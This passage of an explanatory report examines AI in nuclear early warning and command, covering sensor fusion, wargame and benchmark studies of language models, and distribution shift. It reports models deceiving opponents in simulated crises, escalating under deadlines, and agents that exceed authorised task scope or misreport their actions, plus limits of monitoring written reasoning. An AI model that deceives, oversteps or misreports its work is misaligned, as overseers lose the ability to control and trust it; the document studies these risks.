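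The most famous Soviet false alarm was a failure of perception. On 26 September 1983, a new infrared satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unusual angle, which the software classified as heat from rocket engines. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars, which would have detected real missiles several minutes later, picked up nothing.

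A classifier trained on enough examples of sunlit cloud might have rejected those signals. But the system was new, so Soviet engineers had few such examples, and a model can misclassify a kind of reflection absent from its training data as a launch, just as a script can. Petrov also used information that was not in the image, his idea of what an American attack would be meant to achieve.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

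Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if the event it looks for hardly ever happens. The frequency of that event among all the cases examined is called the *base rate*.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that one in every million ambiguous events is an attack. A detector raises the alarm for 99% of attacks and for only 0.1% of harmless events. Out of a billion ambiguous events, 1,000 are attacks, and the detector catches 990 of them. The other 999,999,000 are harmless, but 0.1% of them is still about a million false alarms. So when the alarm goes off, the chance of an attack is

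990 / (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.1%.

By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that an alarm is genuine is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate.

A second sensor of the same quality, with errors unrelated to the first one's, would confirm 99% of the 990 detected attacks, or about 980. It would repeat only 0.1% of the million false alarms, or about 1,000. When both sensors reported an attack, the chance that it was real would be 980 / (980 + 1,000), or about 50%. But if the second sensor made exactly the same errors as the first, it would repeat all one million false alarms, and the chance would stay at 0.1%.

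Real sensors would fall between these extremes. The next table shows what happens if some of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that always triggers a false alarm in the second sensor too, and the rest are unrelated to the second sensor's false alarms.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | False double alarms per billion events | Chance that a double alarm is an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
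| None | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 11,000 | 8% |
| 10% | 101,000 | 1% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

A second sensor loses most of its benefit if just one false alarm in a hundred affects both. Marsh's estimate of the risk of accidental war depends heavily on the assumption that radar and infrared errors are independent. Assuming one false alarm a year, Marsh calculated that two would overlap for long enough to prompt a launch less than once in 19,467 years. If one false alarm in a hundred affected both kinds of sensor, this would happen about once a century.

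The base rate also changes with the political situation. In a severe crisis, one ambiguous event in a thousand might be an attack, and a single alarm from the same detector would then mean a 50% chance of attack. Analysts therefore have good reason to ask whether the political situation makes an attack plausible. The higher base rate also makes false alarms in a crisis especially dangerous, because people have better grounds for believing them.

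Confidence scores of the kind the Defense Innovation Unit wants could hide this problem. Because real attack data hardly exist, developers choose how many attacks to put in the training set. If they make half of the examples attacks, 99.9% of the alarms from a model with the accuracy above would be genuine in training, and its confidence scores would reflect that rate. In real use, where one event in a million is an attack, the model could display "99.9%" next to an alarm that has a 0.1% chance of being right. Developers can correct for this only if they know the true base rate, which is unknown.

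### One model reading both sensors

Missile warning requires both infrared satellites and radars because they measure different things. A learned model that takes in both data streams can undo the separation between them, even though the sensors still differ.

One way is by letting strong evidence from one sensor make up for weak evidence from the other, as the classifier in the meteor example let a flash and a blast make up for missing radioactivity. Sunlight on a cloud could then set off an alarm even if the radar had picked up only noise. The officer would see an alarm based on "infrared and radar data" and may think both sensors had detected an attack.

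Fusion software can also use one sensor to direct the other. If the satellite reports a launch, the software can reasonably search the radar data more closely along the expected path and accept fainter echoes there, but this raises the radar's false-alarm rate in the same place where the satellite's report may be mistaken. If the rate there rose from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a double alarm was genuine would fall from 50% to about 9%.

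Giving each sensor its own model helps, but two models can still make the same errors if the same team trained them on the same simulated attacks. A fault in a shared computer can also affect both. In June 1980, one faulty chip produced reports of submarine-launched missiles and of missiles detected by radar, so someone looking only at the screen would have seen what appeared to be two threats from separate sources.

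The officers recovered because other data reached them directly from the sensors. Pathfinder and its possible successors are meant to provide a single shared picture, which could remove this protection. If every command post relied on one fused display, an error in it would look the same everywhere, so comparing screens would not reveal it.

It is hard to get the benefits of fusion without this risk, because both come from combining evidence across sensors. Fusion detects a faint glider by combining a weak infrared signal with a weak radar signal. Requiring each sensor to detect the target on its own restores the independence but may miss the glider. A reasonable compromise would be to use a fused model to help decide where to look, and count a warning as confirmed only when separately built detectors agree. This would be hard to maintain when only the fused model could detect a target, because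 officials who had paid for the model would be under pressure to treat its output as enough.

Reliance on satellites adds to the problem. If radars detect gliders too late to be of use, a second satellite may serve as the confirmation. The 2011 instruction rated coverage of a region as fully capable only if two infrared satellites could view all of it from different angles. The second angle improves the estimate of a missile's position, but both satellites measure heat. They might not both see the same reflection of sunlight, but a large fire would look hot to both.

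### When better perception would reduce false alarms

There is still a good case for learned perception. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster by combining sensor data. Agahi adds that it could recognise unusual readings from a faulty sensor, which might catch errors unrelated to missiles. Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. The director of the Defense Innovation Unit told C4ISRNET that NORAD had about 12 minutes to decide whether an attack was coming, and that Pathfinder had cut minutes off that work. Horowitz and colleagues make a similar argument for automation in general, although in 2019 they thought machine learning was too immature to run high-risk nuclear tasks without human control.

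In theory, a fused model can outperform two independent detectors that must both agree. If it had learned the true probability of every combination of readings, it could use all the information the agreement rule uses, plus the fine detail that the rule discards. In practice, every model learns those probabilities only approximately, so the objections above still apply.

The argument holds only if operators use a better detector to reduce false alarms rather than to catch more attacks. The invented detector catches 99% of attacks and has a 0.1% false-alarm rate. If its scores for attacks and for harmless events follow bell curves of equal width, moving the curves about 12% further apart would cut false alarms tenfold at the same detection rate. Operators could instead keep the false-alarm rate the same and reduce missed attacks from 1% to about 0.15%. A military worried about stealthy or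 manoeuvring missiles might well prefer the second option.

Learned perception would also help only with errors that arise in perception. A better detector could have helped with the rocket body, the Kuril launches and perhaps the sunlit clouds. It would not have helped with the faulty chip, and it might have classified the simulated attack as real. A program that checked the warning messages against the sensor data would have caught the chip's fault, but it would not need machine learning.

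The hardest condition to meet is showing that the model is good enough. In the example, two independent sensors both give a false alarm about once in a million harmless events. A single fused model that replaced them would need to match that rate. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, ten times better than either sensor, would still fall well short, because only about 1% of its alarms would be genuine.

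To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than one in a million, testers would need about three million independent harmless events without a false alarm. From 1977 to 1983, the United States held an average of 2,685 display conferences a year, counting routine ones. At that pace, collecting three million would take more than 1,100 years. Testers could go much faster by replaying archived sensor data, which contain many more signals than ever led to a conference. But recordings of the same patch of sunlit cloud are not independent tests, and testers would have to restart the count, at least in part, whenever engineers retrained the model or launched a new kind of satellite.

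## What generative models could add to command decisions

A missile detector can only report that something looks like a missile. Much of the work that follows involves language, as officers read intelligence, brief the president, compare options and send messages. Generative models can do some of this work, and armed forces have been trying them out for several years. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) lists early uses in battle planning by the US Marine Corps and Army, along with reports of similar interest in Britain, Australia and China.

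### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Software picks one at random, weighted by probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A one-page answer takes several hundred such steps.

Suppose that after the words "The best response is to", a model gives a probability of 60% to "wait", 30% to "negotiate" and 10% to "strike". (These numbers are invented, and a real model spreads its probabilities over many thousands of words or word fragments.) A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the software favours the more likely words. At temperature *T*, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay the same, so one answer in ten recommends a strike. At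 *T* = 0.5, about 2% of answers do. At zero, the software always picks the most likely word, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next word well across a large body of text. They then train it further, often with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Neither stage produces a readable rule such as "never recommend a nuclear first strike". An operator can write that rule into the prompt, but this only changes how likely the model is to give each answer.

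To turn a model into an agent, developers connect it to ordinary software. The prompt includes a goal and a list of tools, such as a database search. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the model produces the next step. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. The model only produces text, so what an agent can do depends on which requests the software will carry out.

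### Summaries, options and actions

The most modest role for a language model in a command system is summarising intelligence. Suppose 400 reports arrive in the first hour of a crisis. A scripted filter can pick out every report containing the word "mobilisation". But unless a programmer foresaw the case, it can't recognise that a radio intercept and an analyst's note describe the same exercise, or that a third report contradicts them. A language model can often recognise both and condense all 400 reports into a page.

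A summary can change how officers interpret an alarm, even though it doesn't order anything. An alarm is far more likely to be genuine in a severe crisis than in quiet times, and officers rely partly on intelligence to judge which they are in. If a summary leaves out the only report of a scheduled exercise, a false alarm becomes much easier to believe, even if every sentence in the summary is true. Models also sometimes invent facts, but an omission may be harder to catch, because the reader would have to go back to the 400 reports to find it.

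A model could also draft and rank options. Conventional planning software can rank ready-made plans by a specified criterion, such as expected casualties. A language model can also write a new plan, give reasons for it and suggest how the adversary might respond. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, see a use for models in wargames with human players, where they could help a team think through an opponent's likely replies.

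In a real attack, the head of US Strategic Command has about a minute to describe the threat and explain the options, so a generative model that tailors options within seconds would be attractive. But nobody chose the criterion the model uses to rank them. The model can generate reasons for putting one plan first, but those reasons may not be what produced the ranking. The president is also unlikely to consider an option that the model left off the list.

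The most consequential of the three roles is carrying out steps through other software. An agent might reroute messages around a damaged relay, reschedule tanker aircraft or update a target file. A script for the same job follows a fixed sequence and fails on errors its programmer didn't plan for, while an agent can read the error message and try something else. This ability to improvise is the main reason to use an agent, but it also allows the agent to do something nobody approved. A person can reject a bad summary or option before anything happens, but an agent's action may already have taken effect by the time anyone reads about it.

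### The King's College London games

Researchers have tested language models mainly in the second role and beyond it, by asking them to choose what a state should do in a crisis. Payne (2026) went furthest in *AI Arms and Influence*, having models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. One state loosely resembled the United States around 1960, with more warheads and a smaller army, and the other resembled the Soviet Union. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and newer models have since overtaken all three. Each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

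In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from that intention. Both sides committed at the same time, picking their actions from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number that the models did not see, such as 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike on a military target and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war.

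The side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Each action at the nuclear levels had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushed it one to three rungs higher. The opponent saw the result but was not told that it was an accident.

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Nuclear threats and strikes led the other side to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

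The models also deceived each other. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once it was choosing nuclear moves, most of its actions were more aggressive than announced.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline than in open-ended games. In open-ended games, its highest rung was typically 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward), and it lost all four games against the other models. In games with a deadline, its highest rung was typically 900, and it won six of eight. Payne suggests that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute prohibition, and that a losing position with no turns left was enough to make it cross that threshold.

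But the scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening prompts. In one, the enemy was about to launch and "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would mean the destruction of the state and "all options must be considered". The open-ended scenarios were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

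A separate set of simulations gives some support to the idea that models escalate when they are losing. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that in hundreds of runs, first nuclear use tended to come when defeat in a regional war looked imminent rather than at the point of national collapse.

### What the 95% figure counts

Most readers will know Payne's study for a single number. The military analyst Peter W. Singer wrote in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The paper gives the figure twice, for two different things, and both are shares of games:

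| What happened | Share of the 21 games |
| --- | --- |
| At least one side made a nuclear signal or went further | 100% |
| Both sides did so | 95% |
| At least one side reached rung 450 or above, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use | 95% |
| At least one side reached rung 850 or above, a threat of strategic attack | 76% |

The 95% figure for tactical nuclear use means 20 of the 21 games. The exception must be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going past nuclear signalling. Panda and Reddie, who otherwise read the study carefully, give 95% as the share of games in which at least one side signalled, but that happened in all 21.

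The count of tactical use also includes some threats, because it covers every move at 450 or above, and the rungs at 850 and 950 are threats rather than strikes. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The counts also include moves that the accident rule raised to a higher rung. GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice in this way, after choosing rungs 950 and 725. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war.

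Most importantly, counting games is different from counting decisions. With two players choosing in each of 329 turns, the models made 658 choices. Payne lists 28 moves at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made such a move in the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11% of all choices.

The rules of the game probably explain part of the escalation, and a person trying to win would probably learn to escalate too. Players usually gained territory by moving up the escalation ladder and lost it by making concessions. Strategic threats counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more valuable. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the victory conditions did not count deaths.

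The rules can't fully explain the results, though, because different models behaved differently under the same scoring. Claude playing itself reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished in seven, while GPT-5.2 playing itself never reached nuclear use. The scenarios also differed, but such contrasts are still more informative than the overall level of escalation, which Payne could have changed by scoring the game differently.

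### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) replaced the long game with single questions. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, half about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country was asking for advice and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

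In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. No model recommended using nuclear force in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

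It may seem odd that nuclear use could appear in 95% of games and in under 2% of answers, especially as GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Counting by game accounts for a good deal of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained about 32 choices. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the share of games with at least one would be

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%.

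The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, from models that were losing, and from one side's escalation encouraging the other's. A real crisis would have a history of escalation that a single benchmark question lacks, so the benchmark's low figures aren't a safe guide to how a model would behave after a week of rising tension.

The benchmark's most useful finding for command systems is that models often contradicted themselves. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed for only 43% of prompts, and this share ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not know that another run might have given the opposite advice.

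Some of this disagreement comes from the temperature, which Jensen and colleagues set at 1. A command system could use a lower temperature, but a more consistent model may just give the same bad answer every time. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. The share of nuclear options averaged 31% across the models when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. This difference may reflect countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. When advising China, some models cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

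Wording had a smaller effect, but one that is harder to justify. The team added a sentence saying that the state's survival was at risk and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. If one model summarises the intelligence and another drafts options from the summary, a phrase like "existential threat" in the summary could influence the second model's recommendations without anyone having decided that it should.

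Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it rejected arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Testing a model only on crises could therefore give the wrong impression of how it would advise a government on nuclear policy in general.

### Earlier studies

The 2024 studies found much the same with older models, including two that Jensen and colleagues summarise. In one, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries and found that most escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In the other, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China wargame that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when details of the scenario changed.

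In both of those studies the models chose from lists, but Shrivastava and colleagues let five models write their advice freely, as a staff officer would, in a similar US-China crisis. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared every pair, using a score that was 0 for identical texts and close to 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate the score, they tested it on pairs of texts with known differences. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, reordering the text 0.17 and changing its meaning 0.37. They treated 0.25 as the point at which two answers differed in substance. All five models produced answers that differed in substance, and some pairs of recommendations had almost nothing in common.

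Setting the temperature to zero removed the randomness from sampling, but for most of the models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could then change the advice more than random sampling had. So a system that gives repeatable answers in a laboratory can still give different advice when two duty officers describe the same event in different words.

### How much the simulations can tell us

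Simulations like these are good for finding models' tendencies and testing how easily they change. They can also refute general claims. Payne's games, for example, refute the claims that language models always back down in a crisis and that a model which is restrained in one scenario will be restrained in the next. But the simulations can't show how likely a particular command system would be to recommend nuclear use, because the researchers tested general-purpose models through short prompts about fictional or simplified crises. A system in service would have its own instructions, documents, tools and tests, and Jensen and colleagues warn that it might behave quite differently from the underlying model.

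It is also hard to say how bad the results are without comparing them with people's. Payne's study had no human players, and the benchmark has no expert answers to the same questions. Nobody can check the answers against real events either, because there has never been a nuclear war between states.

Fixed options also distort the results. When Jensen's team reran some prompts with "none of the above" as an extra choice, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. Those 14 answers all proposed cooperation with conditions, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing had ruled out.

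Panda and Reddie argue that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. They also offer a plausible explanation for why the models escalate. The classic texts of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials' private doubts mostly stay out of the training data. If this explanation is right, better training might reduce the problem, but it remains a hypothesis because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models learned from.

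Singer argues more basically in the AI Frontiers essay that these studies matter for a real launch only if a leader consults an AI about a nuclear strike or has already handed the decision to one. He thinks both are extremely unlikely for political reasons. This is a good reply to headlines about AI starting a nuclear war, and Payne himself writes that nobody proposes giving such decisions to language models.

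The objection is weaker when models are used to summarise and draft. A president who would never ask a chatbot about a nuclear strike could still receive a briefing that a staff officer prepared with one. The relevant results for these roles are the models' inconsistency and sensitivity to wording, which don't depend on any assumption about delegation.

### Agents that exceed or misreport their tasks

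Crisis simulations provide little evidence about the third role, in which an agent carries out steps itself. The best public evidence comes from companies' tests of whether agents doing office and programming work stay within their instructions and accurately report what they have done.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding agent, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of staying within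 the authorised scope of a task and one of reporting the actions it had taken.

Exceeding its authority and giving a false account of what it did are the two failures that would matter most in an agent with access to a command system. They are worse together, because people can try to undo the damage if the agent reports that it exceeded its authority, but may not know about the damage if the agent gives a false account.

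The trend before this had been encouraging. OpenAI reported that an earlier model in the series, GPT-6 Astra, produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated office tasks, where an agent might share a dashboard too widely or delete data. The improvement is large, but the relative figure doesn't show how often the new model still went wrong. If the older model had failed in one task in ten, the newer one would fail in about one in ninety. That failure rate might be acceptable for an office assistant, but not for software that can change a target file.

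A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. For example, an agent might finish part of a task and not mention that a missing file stopped it from doing the rest.

A missing file is usually a nuisance in an office, but it is more serious in a warning centre, where it could be the radar log. Suppose an officer asks an agent to check a satellite alert against the radar data, and the query fails. If the agent reports that it found nothing to contradict the satellite, the report is true, but the officer may well conclude that the radar data confirm the alert. The officer would then treat the alert as meeting the rule that a warning needs two independent sensors, when only one had been checked, even though both were working normally.

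### From office tasks to nuclear command

There are good reasons to take the office results seriously. Militaries are adapting civilian language models, as Singer notes in the AI Frontiers essay, so an agent in a command system could well share its underlying model with a commercial product. The test situation is also similar in structure, since in both cases the agent has a goal, some tools and a limit on its authority that can get in the way of the goal.

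The results can show that a type of failure exists, but not how often it would occur in a nuclear crisis, which would combine extreme time pressure with damaged equipment and an enemy trying to feed the system false data. GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games is a reason for caution, because someone who had watched only the open-ended games would have wrongly expected restraint under a deadline too. Passing an office test thousands of times may similarly be little evidence of how an agent would behave in a nuclear crisis.

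The cancelled release suggests that testing for these failures can work, because OpenAI's tests caught the problem before any customer used the model. But the newer model had become worse than the one before it, so a military that updated its agents would have to repeat its tests with every version and be willing to keep the old one when the new one failed.

Relying on the agent's written reasoning would also be unwise. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and developers monitor these for signs of trouble. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described results that raised concerns about this method, and it called for ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

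Engineers can constrain a model more dependably through the software around it. Because a model can act only through requests that other software carries out, a scripted rule can refuse some requests and hold others until a person approves. OpenAI already offers settings that require approval before consequential actions. If the software refused every request to use a transmitter that the crew had silenced, an agent restoring a broken link could not switch it on. This approach shares some of the limitations of scripts, since someone has to foresee which actions are dangerous, including those that are harmful only in combination. But listing which systems an agent may use is much easier than predicting everything it might try.

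Because permissions do not ensure that an agent's report is complete, the surrounding software could log every request and its result, and show failed queries to the officer in the warning centre without passing them through the model. If the officer had time to look, they would then see that the radar search had failed, even if the agent's summary omitted it.

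## Why models become unreliable outside the data they were built on

Permissions and logs can limit the damage from a model's wrong answers, but they don't make wrong answers less frequent. A military has to test a model to learn how often it errs, and the results apply only to cases like those tested. This is a problem for nuclear command because the events that matter most are probably the ones that least resemble past data.

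### What a test measures

Suppose a model *f* takes in sensor data *x* and outputs a label *f*(*x*), such as "launch" or "no launch". The correct label is *y*. Let *P* be the distribution behind the training and test data, meaning how often each combination of *x* and *y* occurs there. The model's average error on such data is

R_P(*f*) = the probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* when (*x*, *y*) comes from *P*.

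Testers estimate a model's error rate by running it on examples kept out of training and counting the mistakes. With enough independent examples, the estimate will be close to the true value.

In use, the cases come from a different distribution, *Q*, and the error that matters is R_Q(*f*). This difference between *P* and *Q* is called *distribution shift*. A low R_P(*f*) is by itself no evidence about R_Q(*f*). If *Q* consists mostly of cases that almost never occur under *P*, a model could make almost no errors in testing and still be wrong nearly every time in use.

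Here is an example with invented numbers. A detector misclassifies 0.1% of signals in clear air and 50% of signals that pass through a rare kind of high cloud. If 1% of the test signals pass through such cloud, the measured error is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.6%.

During a winter crisis, 40% of signals might pass through it, and the same detector's error would be

0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 50% ≈ 20%.

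Testers could have done the second calculation in advance if they had recorded the cloud cover and known the winter mix. But if the test data had contained no such cloud, they would have measured an error of 0.1% and lacked the 50% figure that the calculation needs.

### Three kinds of shift

The mildest kind of shift, called *covariate shift*, occurs when familiar objects appear under new conditions. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a change in how often each input occurs while the probability of each label given the input, P(*y*|*x*), stays the same. For example, a new missile-warning satellite might view a known missile from a steeper angle, but the correct label would still be among those the model can assign.

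The link between signal and meaning, P(*y*|*x*), can also change. Suppose a country starts launching satellites on rockets converted from old missiles. The plume looks the same as before, but it no longer usually means a weapon. The false alarm of November 1979, when a simulated attack reached live displays, was an extreme case. Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI fusing all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken it for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains the data a real attack would produce. Only information from outside that data could have exposed the mistake. Training on an unrealistically high share of attacks also gives the model the wrong P(*y*|*x*).

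The third kind, *semantic shift*, occurs when a model encounters a type of event that was absent from its training data. For example, a classifier whose only labels are "ballistic missile", "space launch" and "fire" might be given data on a satellite breaking up as it re-enters the atmosphere, and all three labels would be wrong. More examples of the old categories might well help a model handle a new viewing angle, but they would not help here.

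### Wrong and confident at once

Many models also calculate a confidence level for each answer. A model is *calibrated* if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Calibration, like error, is an average over a distribution, so a model can be calibrated on *P* and badly miscalibrated on *Q*.

A standard classifier divides 100% of its probability among the labels it has, leaving none for "something else". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained only to tell cats from dogs. Given a picture of an airplane, the model may confidently answer "cat" if the airplane has a feature that separated cats from dogs in training.

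Confidence can also rise as an input moves away from the training data. Take a detector that uses only heat, on an invented scale, and calculates

*s* = 2 × (heat − 5), confidence in a launch = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

In the training data, sunlit clouds have a heat of about 3.5 and launches about 6.5. The detector gives the clouds a 5% chance of being a launch and the launches 95%, which is reasonable. A burning fuel depot with a heat of 10 makes *s* equal 10, so the detector gives it a 99.995% chance of being a launch, its most confident estimate of the three, even though the fire least resembles the training data.

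If a model used only temperature, engineers could add an alert for any launch hotter than those on file. A real model combines thousands of measurements, and an input can be ordinary on each one but new in combination, so alerts on individual measurements would miss it.

### The Air Force test and Maven

The best-known military case is a test of an experimental target-recognition program that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well with data from one sensor, which viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90%.

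The 90% is the program's confidence after the switch. Simpson described its accuracy before the switch only as good. He gave round figures and no sample size, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which change made the program less accurate. The case is useful because the program's confidence, at 90%, was so far above its accuracy, at 25%. An officer who had discarded every detection below, say, 80% confidence would probably have kept most of the wrong ones. A new warning satellite would change the sensor and angle in a similar way.

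Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses learned models to find military objects in satellite and drone images, provides a comparison with people. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024:

| | Maven | Human analysts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects correctly identified, overall | about 60% | 84% |
| In bad weather or poor visibility | below 30% | no figure given |

The empty cell for analysts' accuracy in fog matters because fog hides things from people too. If their accuracy had also halved, it would have been about 42%. Part of Maven's drop probably came from information missing from the images, which no model could have recovered.

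According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, the programme's algorithms had trouble with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Missing information had little to do with these failures, since a person can easily recognise a tank without a turret. Both are examples of covariate shift, the mildest kind of distribution shift, in which the inputs change but the correct labels for them do not. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images. In 2021–22 the programme narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

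These figures are old for this field. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, now says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its models' accuracy has improved "to meet or exceed human" performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. This may well be true, since image recognition has improved a great deal, but the agency gives no figures, including for accuracy in bad weather, which is what matters here. Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that algorithms can handle more data than people but are not necessarily more accurate.

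Better recognition also doesn't help when the meaning of a signal has changed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. The building had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated it from the rest of the site between 2013 and 2016. Air Force Times reports that, according to people who knew of the preliminary findings, US Central Command had used outdated intelligence. Former officials blamed the people who maintained the data, not Maven. Software could have located the building perfectly and still have listed it as a target a decade after it stopped being one.

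### Hallucination and guessing

A *hallucination* is a statement that a generative model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. The nearest equivalent in a classifier is a confident misclassification. A language model can always compute a most likely next word, so it can write a fluent answer even if its training data did not contain the relevant fact.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

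incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate excludes correct answers and measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't answer correctly. A rate of 59% means that, in those cases, the model gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and a partial answer or none the rest of the time. It doesn't mean that 59% of all the model's answers were false.

In the autumn of 2026, the rates for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

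Multiplying the guessing rate by the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly gives the number of wrong answers:

| Model | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17 |

(The 65% is not a published figure. It follows from the model's guessing rate and its net score of 48, which is correct answers minus wrong ones.)

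Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than Argon but also gives about eight times as many wrong answers. The extra correct answers may be worth the extra errors for a staff officer who can look things up, but the errors probably matter more in a summary that goes to a president with seven minutes to decide.

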